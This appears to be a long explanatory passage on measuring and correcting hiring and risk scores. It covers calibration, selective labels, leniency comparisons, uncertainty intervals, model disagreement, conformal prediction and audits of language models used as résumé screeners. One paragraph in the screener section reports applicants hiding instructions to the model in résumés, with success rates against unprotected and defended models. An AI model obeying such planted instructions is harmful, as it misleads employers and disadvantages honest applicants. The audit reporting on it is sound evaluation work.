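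They propose measuring miscalibration by the most that any decision-maker could lose by trusting the score, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If this value is low, nobody loses much by trusting the score, whatever their costs and cut-offs. They prove that it is never more than twice the expected calibration error. The firm's payoffs from its best and worst interviews differ by $15,000, so the table's error of 0.011 could cost it at most $330 per person scored. If the table is taken at face value, the 200 interviews in the 0.10 to 0.15 band lose $60,000 in total, so the actual cost is $60 per person scored.

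The drawback, which Bairaktari and colleagues identified, is that no finite record can estimate the loss without bands. They have the decision-maker round the score to a band before acting on it. Rossellini and colleagues keep the exact score, but their guarantee covers fewer decisions. They look for the range of scores with the largest total error, which is 0.008 in the table because of the eight missing hires. They prove that a firm acting on a cut-off loses at most twice that, compared with any other rule under which a higher score never hurts a candidate. The comparison leaves out rules such as interviewing only people who score between 0.20 and 0.50, which few employers would want.

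Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start instead from what users of predictions need. A score is decision calibrated for a set of decision-makers if each of them can work out in advance, from the scores alone, the average loss from their decisions. This also guarantees that none of them could do better by using another member's decision rule.

If the actual rates are right, the score in the table fails on both counts. Based on the scores, interviewing everyone above 0.10 should produce 84 hires and a gain of $585,000, but it produces 76 hires and $465,000. The firm would have gained $525,000 by using a cutoff of 0.15, which the scores would recommend only to an employer with higher interview costs.

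Zhao and colleagues developed decision calibration for predictions with many possible outcomes, where full calibration needs too much data. Suppose the firm wanted probabilities for four outcomes: the firm rejects the candidate, the candidate declines, the recruit leaves within a year, or the recruit stays. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts, so 1,000 past interviews would provide only three or four cases for each on average. Decision calibration only has to separate forecasts that lead to different actions, so the data it needs grows far more slowly with the number of outcomes. In a test on images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, a hospital that trusted the original model would have had much larger losses than it expected. After the correction, its expected and actual losses would have nearly matched. With many outcomes, though, checking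 decision calibration can take too much computing time. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the decision has only two possible actions.

### Why a person has no single true probability

Suppose a career changer with a certificate scores 0.20. Among applicants with that score, the firm hired 20% overall, 8% of the career changers, and 30% of the career changers with a certificate. All three rates are correct, and she belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call the question of which rate applies to her the reference class problem.

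Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define a person's true probability as the chance of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. This probability therefore changes when the firm adds a work test or drops a question from its form, even though the applicant is the same. Hullman similarly argues that a doctor or employer may have to defend one particular choice, and that knowing a model is calibrated doesn't show how much information about that case it lacked.

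In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu uses the problem to challenge a common argument about fairness. Many writers hold that if a score is calibrated for men and for women, it "means the same thing" for a man and a woman who share it. Hu replies that the man and woman also belong to many other groups, and the score will be miscalibrated in some of them. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because the people any other predictor misjudges can be put into a group of their own.

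The firm can identify that last group only after the interviews. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to demand accuracy for such groups, and ask for it only in groups that could have been identified from the data beforehand. This seems the right standard for an employer, but it doesn't give the career changer a single probability, because she belongs to many such groups. The rate for the most specific group uses the most information about her, so it is the best guide to a decision if the firm knows it precisely, which is rare. The 30% comes from ten people, and its interval runs from 0.11 to 0.60.

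### Language models as résumé screeners

All of these checks need a record of outcomes, and employers who ask a general-purpose language model to grade résumés usually don't have one. Castleman, Shen and colleagues note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that few studies have measured whether such judgements are valid. One reason is that outsiders can't get a large set of résumés that has a known correct ranking and that the models haven't seen in training.

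In their November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by building résumés whose ranking they already knew. For each of the 14 roles, they wrote one résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then made 14 variants of it by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Fifteen experts compared pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their judgements agreed with the intended order. The four open-weight models then judged every résumé 20 times.

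Scores from 0 to 100 were much more sensitive to changes in qualifications than pass-or-fail decisions. When a résumé lost three required qualifications, the average score fell in 13 or 14 of the 14 roles, depending on the model, while the pass rate fell in two to 12. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the average score in nine to 14 roles and the pass rate in at most four. Part of the difference for preferred qualifications comes from the design, because a résumé that already passes every time can't pass more often. When one required qualification was missing, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings from 1 to 5 reflected the loss more often than its scores from 0 to 100.

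The models' scores also had no common scale. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass or fail decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. At these cut-offs, a résumé scored 65 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others. Even the best cut-off matched the decisions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B only about 80% of the time, averaged over passes and fails. Roy and colleagues call this poor calibration, but they compare each model's scores with its own decisions. The résumés were synthetic, so nobody interviewed or hired the candidates, and a score of 73 might correspond to a hire rate of 0.05 or 0.50.

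When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first, so a weaker candidate could win by being listed second. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, though that doubles the number of comparisons.

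Some scores moved for reasons unrelated to qualifications. The audit found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes, but individual scores did change with the surname. GPT-OSS-120B, whose cut-off was 73, gave otherwise identical résumés 55 and 78 under two surnames. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and others went in the opposite direction, so they are better evidence of instability than of bias. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés. These succeeded about 96% of the time against unprotected models and less than 6% of the time against the best safeguards. A successful instruction raises the score but not the person's chance of being hired, so a calibration table made before applicants learned to do this would overstate later candidates' chances.

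A firm can still turn such a score into a probability with the same table as before, grouping past candidates by their mark out of 100 and counting the hires in each group. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each type of job. With 50 interviews a round, a pilot can reveal a gross error but can't show whether a mark of 73 means a probability of 0.08 or 0.12. The firm also has to keep the model, the instructions and the form of the question fixed while it collects results, because changing any of them can change the scores. Hullman suspects that organisations mostly check calibration before they start using a model and only sporadically afterwards. If the supplier replaces the language model every few months, the firm would have to rescore its past candidates with each new version, which it can do only if it has kept their résumés.

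## Learning from outcomes seen only for selected applicants

The calibration table in the previous section is based on 1,000 interviews from 20 rounds in which 20,000 people applied. The firm doesn't know how the other 19,000 would have done.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave that name to the problem of seeing outcomes only for selected cases. A "label" is the known outcome of a past case. In the paper's main example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge grants bail. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test on past loans measures a model's error only for the people the bank lent to.

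Outcomes for accepted applicants can differ greatly from outcomes for applicants as a whole. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied small loans made in Spain by the lender Monedo. Among applicants accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the 1,967 approved at random. In the researchers' simulations, testing a score on past borrowers greatly underestimated how many of the loans it approved would go bad, giving about 1% when the true figure was 21%.

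The filter can also be a model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a decision-maker whose own model sets the cut-off and who sees outcomes only for people above it. If a firm's model wrongly gives everyone in a trade a score of 0.05, below the cut-off, the firm hires none of them and so sees no outcomes that could correct the mistake.

### How old choices get into a new score

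Suppose a hiring round has 1,000 applicants, 500 with a background the recruiters know well (type X) and 500 with one they don't (type Y). The recruiters interview 40 Xs and 10 Ys, and the firm hires four of the Xs and three of the Ys. A model could learn from this round in three ways.

| What the model learns to predict | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an interview | 40/500 = 0.080 | 10/500 = 0.020 |
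| Getting hired, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 4/500 = 0.008 | 3/500 = 0.006 |
| Getting hired, among people interviewed | 4/40 = 0.10 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The first model copies the recruiters and prefers X by four to one. The second uses real results but still prefers X, because it counts the 490 Ys whom nobody interviewed as failures. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that, with both methods, the more prejudiced past decision-makers were against a group, the lower that group's predictions are. On Monedo's data, counting every rejected applicant as a bad borrower did worst of the ten training methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared. About 31% of the loans that model approved would have gone bad, compared with 24% for a model that ignored the rejected applicants.

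Inconsistent recruiters do less damage to what a model learns. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who prefers the weaker type of candidate but sometimes picks the better one for random reasons such as mood or weather. If this happens often enough, even a model that counts rejected applicants as failures learns which type is better. If the true success rates are 0.10 for X and 0.30 for Y, and equal numbers apply, the model learns this once Ys get more than a quarter of the interviews. In the table they got a fifth, which is too few.

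Training only on interviewed people, as Li and colleagues did, avoids inheriting the filter in this way but can cause the opposite error. Rambachan and Roth assume that recruiters act on things the data leave out, such as the tone of a covering letter. Recruiters biased against Ys would then interview only the Ys who seemed outstanding, so the few Ys with results would be better than other Ys, and the model would rate all Ys too highly. This effect, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal, might explain part of the 0.30.

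### Reweighting past outcomes

The firm is considering a new rule that would interview 20 Xs and 30 Ys. It can estimate the yield from the old interviews by counting each result more or less heavily:

weight = chance of an interview under the new rule / chance of an interview under the old one.

An X had a 0.08 chance of an interview and would now have 0.04, so each X result counts half. A Y had a 0.02 chance and would now have 0.06, so each Y result counts three times. The estimate is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 3 = 11 hires from 50 interviews, a yield of 22%, compared with 14% for the recruiters. At the example's prices, the gain per round would rise from $30,000 to $90,000.

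Nine of those 11 estimated hires are extrapolated from the three Ys the firm hired. If it had hired two of the ten Ys instead, the estimate would be 16%. The 95% interval for the Y rate runs from about 7% to 65% by the exact binomial method, which is more cautious than the Wilson formula used so far. If the X rate is held at 10%, the new rule's yield could be between 8% and 43%.

More interviews would narrow that interval, but the method would still depend on its main assumption, that interviewed and rejected applicants with the same record are equally likely to be hired if interviewed. Suppose the ten Ys got interviews because their covering letters stood out, and the firm's data leave the letters out. If the firm would hire only 5% of the other 490 after interviewing them, a rule that ignores the letters would produce about 3.7 hires, a yield of 7%, and lose about $20,000 a round. The reweighted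 estimate would still be 22%. Li and colleagues had some grounds for the assumption because their recruiters worked from much the same standardised fields as the researchers. But a recruiter could see which university someone attended, while the data held only its rank and region.

Reweighting also works only if every kind of applicant the new rule would choose had some chance of being chosen under the old one. If the recruiters had interviewed no Ys, there would be no results to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when no hidden information influenced the decisions. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases that experts decide consistently. This helps only if the experts are right when they agree, which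 is what a firm checking its recruiters wants to find out.

On Monedo's loans, reweighting predicted how a score would perform about as well overall as ignoring the rejected applicants did. Kozodoi and colleagues did better by filling in the missing outcomes. They drew a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using the probability from an earlier score, then repeated the draws many times and averaged the results. Their estimates of the share of bad loans were off by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for reweighting and 3.6 for ignoring the rejected applicants. The method depends on the earlier score, but in their simulations it did better than leaving out the rejected applicants even when that score was badly distorted.

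### Comparing strict and lenient screeners

Many firms already have something close to an experiment in their records. Suppose the firm assigns applications to screeners at random. A lenient screener reads 1,000 applications and interviews 80 people, of whom the firm hires eight. A strict one reads another 1,000 and interviews 40, of whom it hires five. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the lenient screener's extra interviews brought in

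(8 − 5) / (80 − 40) = 0.075

hires each. That is below break-even, and the firm should not interview more people of the kind that only the lenient screener accepts.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same differences to test a model, in a method called contraction. The firm removes the 40 lowest-scoring people from the lenient screener's 80 and compares the remaining 40 with the strict screener's 40. If the remaining group contains six hires against the strict screener's five, the score did better at narrowing the pile. Everyone in the comparison has a known result, so the firm doesn't have to guess how rejected applicants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the random assignment of judges in their 2018 evaluation of bail predictions. The method suits courts better than hiring, because a lenient judge releases most defendants, while this lenient screener interviewed 8% of applicants,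 and the firm can use the score only to remove people from those 80, not to add anyone from the other 920.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out the conditions for comparing screeners. The assignment of applications must be as good as random, at least among screeners who could have received the same application. Screeners must affect results only by granting or refusing interviews, so a lenient screener who also coaches candidates makes the comparison invalid. Lenient screeners must also broadly accept the people strict ones would accept. Otherwise, the 0.075 combines the effect of people only the lenient screeners accept with that of people only the strict ones accept.

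A screener's leniency has to be estimated. When there are many screeners with few cases each, some look lenient only because they happened to receive strong applicants, and this biases the result towards the naive comparison of interviewed people. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues correct this by leaving each applicant out when calculating the leniency of that applicant's screener. The method also needs a lot of data. With the two screeners above, the firm would need about 36,000 applications to estimate the 0.075 to within four percentage points. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies when differences in leniency can determine a model's error exactly, and calls the conditions overly strong.

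Li and colleagues, whose résumé study a later section covers, used differences in screeners' leniency to check their reweighting. If applicants chosen by strict screeners do no better than those chosen by lenient ones, the screeners probably aren't acting on useful information missing from the data.

### Bounds on what the firm cannot see

A firm that trusts none of these assumptions can work out how good or bad the missing results could be. Manski developed this approach for selectively observed data from 1989 onwards. Suppose the new list contains 50 applicants. It includes 20 Xs whom the recruiters also interviewed, two of whom were hired, and all ten Ys they interviewed, three of whom were hired. The other 20 are Ys with no result. The list would yield five hires if none of those 20 would be hired and 25 if all of them would, so its hire rate is between 10% and 50%. The recruiters' 14%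 lies inside that range, so the firm can't tell from the records alone which list is better. With less overlap between the lists, the range would be wider.

Sometimes bounds do settle a comparison. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that for some existing yes-or-no rules they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. They measure fairness by the gap between the groups' selection rates.

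The firm usually has to add some assumption, but it can choose a weak one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst state how far the success rate of unselected people may differ from that of selected people with the same record. If the 20 unseen Ys are at most 15 percentage points worse than the ten the firm interviewed, their success rate is between 0.15 and 0.30 and the new list yields 16% to 22%. If they are 20 points worse, the yield falls to 14% and the new list loses its advantage. Rambachan and colleagues call the gap at which this happens the breakdown level.

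They applied the idea to personal loans at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden differences, a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they worked out how large the hidden differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to vanish. Someone still has to judge whether hidden differences that large are plausible. A gap of 20 points between two sets of Ys seems quite possible if recruiters read the letters, but much less so if they saw only the fields in the database.

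### A small randomly chosen group

The firm can also try out some of the Ys its recruiters rejected. Suppose that in each round it takes five of its 50 places from Xs and gives them to Ys drawn at random from those rejected. After ten rounds it has 50 results. If it hired 15 of these Ys, the interval for their hire rate runs from 0.19 to 0.44, well above the Xs' 0.10. If it hired three, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.16, which rules out a rate near 0.30. Because the Ys were drawn at random, neither conclusion depends on what the recruiters saw.

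If the true rate for the rejected Ys is 0.05, the 50 interviews cost the firm $37,500 in lost hires. Adopting the new rule by mistake would cost about $50,000 more per round than keeping the old one. The firm could learn more from a random sample of all applicants, such as whether the whole score is calibrated, but most of the interviews would go to people with little chance of success. Interviewers should not know which candidates were randomly selected, since they might treat them differently.

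Cowgill reports an experiment along these lines at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm overrode the human screeners at random, and interviewers did not know who had chosen each candidate. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. Estimating that figure from old records would have required further assumptions.

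The draw doesn't have to give everyone the same chance. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes that insurers pick claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In the paper's simulations, a model learned the true pattern under this random selection but could fail to learn it when the insurer always investigated the highest-scoring claims.

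### What to record from the first day

A firm that plans to use any of these methods should keep a record for every applicant, including the ones it rejects:

- the application data as they stood when the firm decided, along with the score and the version of the model behind it;
- the probability with which the firm selected that person;
- the name of the screener and how the firm assigned the application;
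- any decision that overrode the score, and the reason;
- the interview result, the offer, whether the candidate accepted, and later job performance.

Of these items, firms are most likely to omit the probability of selection, and they can't recover it exactly afterwards. When recruiters choose freely, the firm has to estimate each person's chance from the recruiters' past choices, and a small error matters a great deal when the chance is low. Recording 0.02 for someone whose chance was 0.01, for example, halves the weight given to that person's result. With a random draw the firm knows the probability, which was 5 in 490 for each rejected Y in the first round above. A fixed cut-off gives probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and the firm can't use weighting to learn anything about the people at 0.

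Reasons for overrides matter because the assumption behind reweighting fails when staff act on facts outside the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant by hand over a court judgment that the score doesn't include. They say a lender can change its scores over time and still rely on the assumption if it documents every change and knows exactly how it approved each loan. Revelas and colleagues prove that if selection depends only on past recorded cases, the firm can update its model as though it had chosen cases at random. The model may still learn slowly or get stuck.

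Kozodoi and colleagues, whose method depends on data about rejected applicants, acknowledge that storing such data raises hard questions of privacy and consumer protection. A firm can intrude less on these applicants' privacy by keeping only the fields the score uses, but then it can't discover later that another part of the application mattered.

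## Measuring the uncertainty of scores and ranks

Candidate B's interval, 0.06 to 0.51, came from counting ten past interviews. A model that weighs dozens of facts about each applicant provides no such count, so the firm has to measure the uncertainty of its scores another way. A score may be wrong because the model learned from too few past cases, because the applicant's own data are noisy, or because the firm picked one of several equally accurate models. Each source of error needs its own test, and an interval that covers one can miss the others.

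### Too little data

The usual way to measure a score's uncertainty is the bootstrap, which estimates how far a person's score would move if the firm had trained its model on another sample of the same size from the same population (*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, 2026). The firm draws 1,000 cases at random from its 1,000 past interviews, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the model to this sample and scores the current applicants. After several hundred repeats, the middle 95% of each applicant's scores form an interval.

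The bootstrap only resamples the cases the firm already has. In about one sample in seven, neither of the two past hires like B appears, and a model that relied on his trade alone would score him at zero. If the firm had hired none of the ten past applicants like B, every sample would give zero and the interval would have no width, whereas the Wilson formula gives 0 to 0.28. Bootstrap intervals are therefore least reliable for applicants with few similar past cases.

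A Bayesian model avoids this by starting from a stated range of plausible values and updating it with each case. If the firm first treats every hire rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, two hires in ten cases give a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.52, and no hires in ten give 0 to 0.28. With so few cases, these intervals depend heavily on the starting range, and the next section covers how to choose a better one. Bayesian versions of large neural networks also need a lot of computation.

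Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how quickly this kind of error shrinks as the sample grows. They fitted the same model to 100 random samples and used each version to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant in 100 test patients. The middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 patients per sample, and 0.04 with 10,000. Accuracy and calibration over all patients hardly changed, so the difference would not have shown up in a calibration table.

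Ranks can change more than scores because many applicants have nearly equal scores, so the firm should also record who reaches the top 50 in each refit. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent for the top fifth, using 1,000 refits of a model that ranked 15,540 applicants to a selective American university. Only 9% of applicants made the top fifth in at least 97.5% of the refits, and 60% missed it just as consistently. The other 31% moved in and out. So in any one refit, more than half of the top fifth were people who missed it in more than 2.5% of the refits.

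### Noisy measurement

More past cases don't help if the information about the applicant is itself unsteady. Someone might do better on a test on another day, or get a different mark from another reader. The direct check is to score the same people twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability of the score, which is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Psychologists use it to calculate the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical error in one person's score:

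SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores across people.

Suppose the firm marks résumés out of 100, with an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.84. The SEM is 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, so a 95% interval reaches about 12 points either side of the mark. The difference between two applicants' marks includes the errors in both, so its typical error is 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. An applicant who is truly five points better will get the lower mark about 28% of the time. Averaging four independent markings halves the SEM and reduces that chance to 12%.

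The measured reliability depends on what the firm changes between markings. A language model set to return its most likely answer gives the same text nearly the same mark every time, so its reliability appears close to 1, even though the mark might have been different if the applicant had used another template. Repeated markings give a better estimate if the firm varies everything that could have been different without changing the applicant's qualifications.

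Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, ran this kind of test. For each of 17 occupations, they invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout of a badly converted file. An automatic check for changed facts removed five of the 510 résumés. Six open-weight language models then scored each résumé separately, which ruled out the order effects that Roy and colleagues found when models compared two résumés side by side.

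Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of the pairs where one was stronger. But putting both résumés in a pair into a new form changed 29.6% of its comparisons. For the other models, this rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B in the chat format it was built for raised its accuracy from 62.2% to 78.1% but reduced the share of changed comparisons only from 35.7% to 29.6%. For one of the weaker models, jumbled layouts changed 47% of comparisons and extra wording changed 25%.

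These figures overstate the harm somewhat, because a change can correct a mistake, and because three of the 15 pairs in each occupation were between candidates at the same level, where the slightest movement in scores counts as a change. The candidates were also invented and the models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, so a larger commercial system may be steadier. Stability isn't enough, though, since two simple keyword-matching methods changed only 4% to 5% of comparisons but gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time. Castleman and colleagues found a related fault, that language models do not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

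A firm could run this test on its own screener by rewriting 50 old résumés in a few forms and measuring how much the scores change. Unlike a calibration check, the test needs no interview results.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the firm builds two models that perform equally well on data from past interviews. One gives an applicant 0.08 and the other gives her 0.14, so whether she scores above the break-even point depends on which model the firm happened to keep. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

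Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two admissions models that differed only in their training data: one year of applications for the first and two years for the second. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the average gap was about one and a half tenths. The rankings matched most closely at the top and bottom. This is of limited help to a firm with 50 interview places and 1,000 applicants, because two models can have the same top 100 but different top 50s.

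Even with identical training data, a person's score can depend on chance, because neural networks start training from random settings and see the cases in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted models 100 times, changing only this randomness. The neural networks' predictions for individuals moved about as much as when the researchers replaced the training data. Simpler logistic regressions were often about as accurate and much steadier. Miller and Blume recommend choosing the steadier model when accuracy is similar.

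A firm can also measure how often two refits disagree about a decision. If an applicant is above the cut-off in 30 of 100 refits, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs of refits disagree, or 42%. The maximum for any applicant is about 50%. The firm can reduce this kind of error by averaging the scores from many refits.

Averaging doesn't settle which kind of model to build or how to define its inputs. Barreñada and colleagues varied those choices too, combining 33 ways of modelling, six ways of handling the data and three hospitals as the source of patients. They fitted each of the 594 combinations to 100 samples, giving 59,400 models. Even with 10,000 patients per sample, the estimates for one patient spanned 0.39 on average, compared with 0.04 when only the sample varied. On average, 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of the surgery threshold from the majority, compared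 with 12% with samples of 400. Part of the spread comes from real differences between hospitals rather than arbitrary choices, but a narrow bootstrap interval can still greatly understate the uncertainty.

How serious the disagreement between similarly accurate models looks depends on how it is measured. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) tested whether any model of nearly equal accuracy would contradict the chosen one. In data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants got conflicting predictions from models whose error rates were within 1% of the best. These are worst-case figures, because one dissenting model is enough for a defendant to be counted. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions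 overlap, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case figures suggest. For the firm, the share of plausible models that would shortlist an applicant is more useful than a worst-case figure.

Language models disagree too. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three of them gave different final verdicts on 39% of résumés.

A firm's past records can sometimes show which of two disagreeing models is wrong. Suppose one model gives 100 past interviewees an average score of 0.25 and the other gives them 0.10. If the firm hired 12 of the 100, the interval for the true rate is 0.07 to 0.20, which rules out 0.25, so the firm should lower the first model's scores for that group. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that looks for such groups and moves the two models closer together. The method can't help where the firm has too few results to tell which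 model is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) raises the question of how anyone can justify a serious decision based on one model when an equally good one supports the opposite. A firm can at least identify the applicants for whom this happens and have a person review them.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees how often its range will be right, and it works with any model. It gives a set of possible outcomes, rather than an interval for the score, and that set contains the actual outcome at least, say, 95% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which the firm could apply as follows.

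1. Set aside past cases that the model did not train on. The firm can use the 1,000 interviews from its calibration table.
2. For each case, calculate the misfit, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For someone with a score of 0.20, the misfit is 0.80 if the firm hired them and 0.20 if it didn't.
3. Sort the misfits and take the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases and α is the error rate the firm accepts. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, that is the 951st smallest. This is the threshold.
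4. For a new applicant, include "hired" in the set if its misfit would be at or below the threshold, and do the same for "rejected".

The guarantee holds because, if the new applicant comes from the same population as the past cases, her misfit is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sorted order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 951st.

The table shows the results if everyone in a band has the band's average score.

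| Guarantee | Threshold | Scores below 0.15 | Scores of 0.15 to 0.25 | Scores above 0.25 | Sets containing the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.80 | rejected | either | either | 96% |
| 90% | 0.60 | rejected | rejected | either | 92% |
| 80% | 0.20 | rejected | rejected | neither | 87% |

The method meets its guarantee at every level, but the firm learns almost nothing from it. No applicant gets a set containing only "hired". At 80%, the 50 strongest candidates get an empty set, which can't contain the true outcome. Candidates A and B get the same set in every row, because the set depends only on the score and not on how many past cases support it.

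Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, points out that a prediction of "either" class always counts as correct. A method that returned "either" for 950 people and an empty set for 50 would meet a 95% guarantee but be useless. In practice, almost 19% of the conformal sets were empty for one breast cancer dataset in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021).

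The cause is outcome uncertainty. If a candidate's true probability is exactly 0.20, "rejected" is right for 80% of people like her, so only "either" is right at least 95% of the time. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, makes this point and proves that a similar method can't give a short interval for the probability without further assumptions. When no two applicants have exactly the same record, an interval that is valid for every possible pattern in the data must contain the outcome, 0 or 1, as often as it is required to contain the probability. If everyone's true probability were 0.20, her formula implies that a 95% interval would be at least 0.875 long on average, however many cases the firm had. The Wilson intervals for A and B are shorter because they assume that the 500 or ten past applicants really were like A or B.

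### When the guarantee fails

The 95% guarantee is an average over everyone. In the first row of the table, the set contains the actual result for all applicants who score above 0.15, but for only 92% of those between 0.05 and 0.15. It contains the actual result for 60 of the 100 people the firm hired. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as applying to each individual. Some versions of the guarantee hold within chosen groups, but they need more data.

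The guarantee also requires new applicants to resemble the past cases. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, used records from a hospital in India to train five models to detect kidney disease, with a conformal target of 90%. The sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of other patients in the same dataset, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients in Boston. This was a harsh test, since kidney disease was much rarer in the Boston group and seven of the 24 inputs were missing.

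In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Chorok Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task. Standard tests for changes in the data detected a change in all eight tasks, so they couldn't identify which models would fail. Models that relied heavily on one input tended to lose the most coverage, though one such model lost almost none.

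A hiring firm's applicants change when it advertises somewhere new or when more people polish their résumés with AI. Even without such changes, the firm's 1,000 results come from people whom recruiters chose to interview, so the guarantee covers only new people like them, not everyone who applies. A later section covers conformal selection, a related method that aims to limit the share of failures on a shortlist.

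### Uncertain ranks on a hiring platform

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, tested a way of showing uncertain ranks on a widely used hiring platform. They could run the platform's scoring model but not retrain it, which ruled out the bootstrap. Instead they hid randomly chosen features of each candidate's profile, scored what was left, and repeated this to get a spread of scores per candidate. They then drew one score from each candidate's spread, ranked everyone, and repeated the draw many times. They took the share of draws in which a candidate came third, for example, as the probability of third place. From these probabilities they calculated each candidate's average rank and how widely the ranks were scattered.

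They tried this on 16 job postings, assuming 1,000 candidates for each and a recruiter who sees 50. They compared the usual top 50 with the top 50 by average rank. The two lists had no names in common for a business development manager and 41 in common for a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, an overlap of 0.695 when the number of people on both lists is divided by the number on either. In a typical posting the lists shared about 13 names. In five postings they shared five or fewer, while two lists drawn at random would share two or three.

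Nair and colleagues conclude that shortlists based on a single score are close to arbitrary. The overlaps are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because hiding features measures how sensitive a score is to each piece of information, not how likely the score is to be wrong. If a nurse's score depends mainly on her licence, hiding the licence makes her score drop sharply, although nobody doubts that she has one. A model trained on a million cases could be as sensitive as one trained on a hundred. The average rank under masking is also partly a different ranking, which favours people whose strengths are spread over many features.

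They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true ranking and added random noise to the scores. Ranking by average rank recovered the true ranking much better than ranking by one noisy score. But the simulated scores were centred on the true values, and scores produced by masking may not be. They had no true outcomes from the platform itself, as they acknowledge, so nobody can say which shortlist contained the better candidates.

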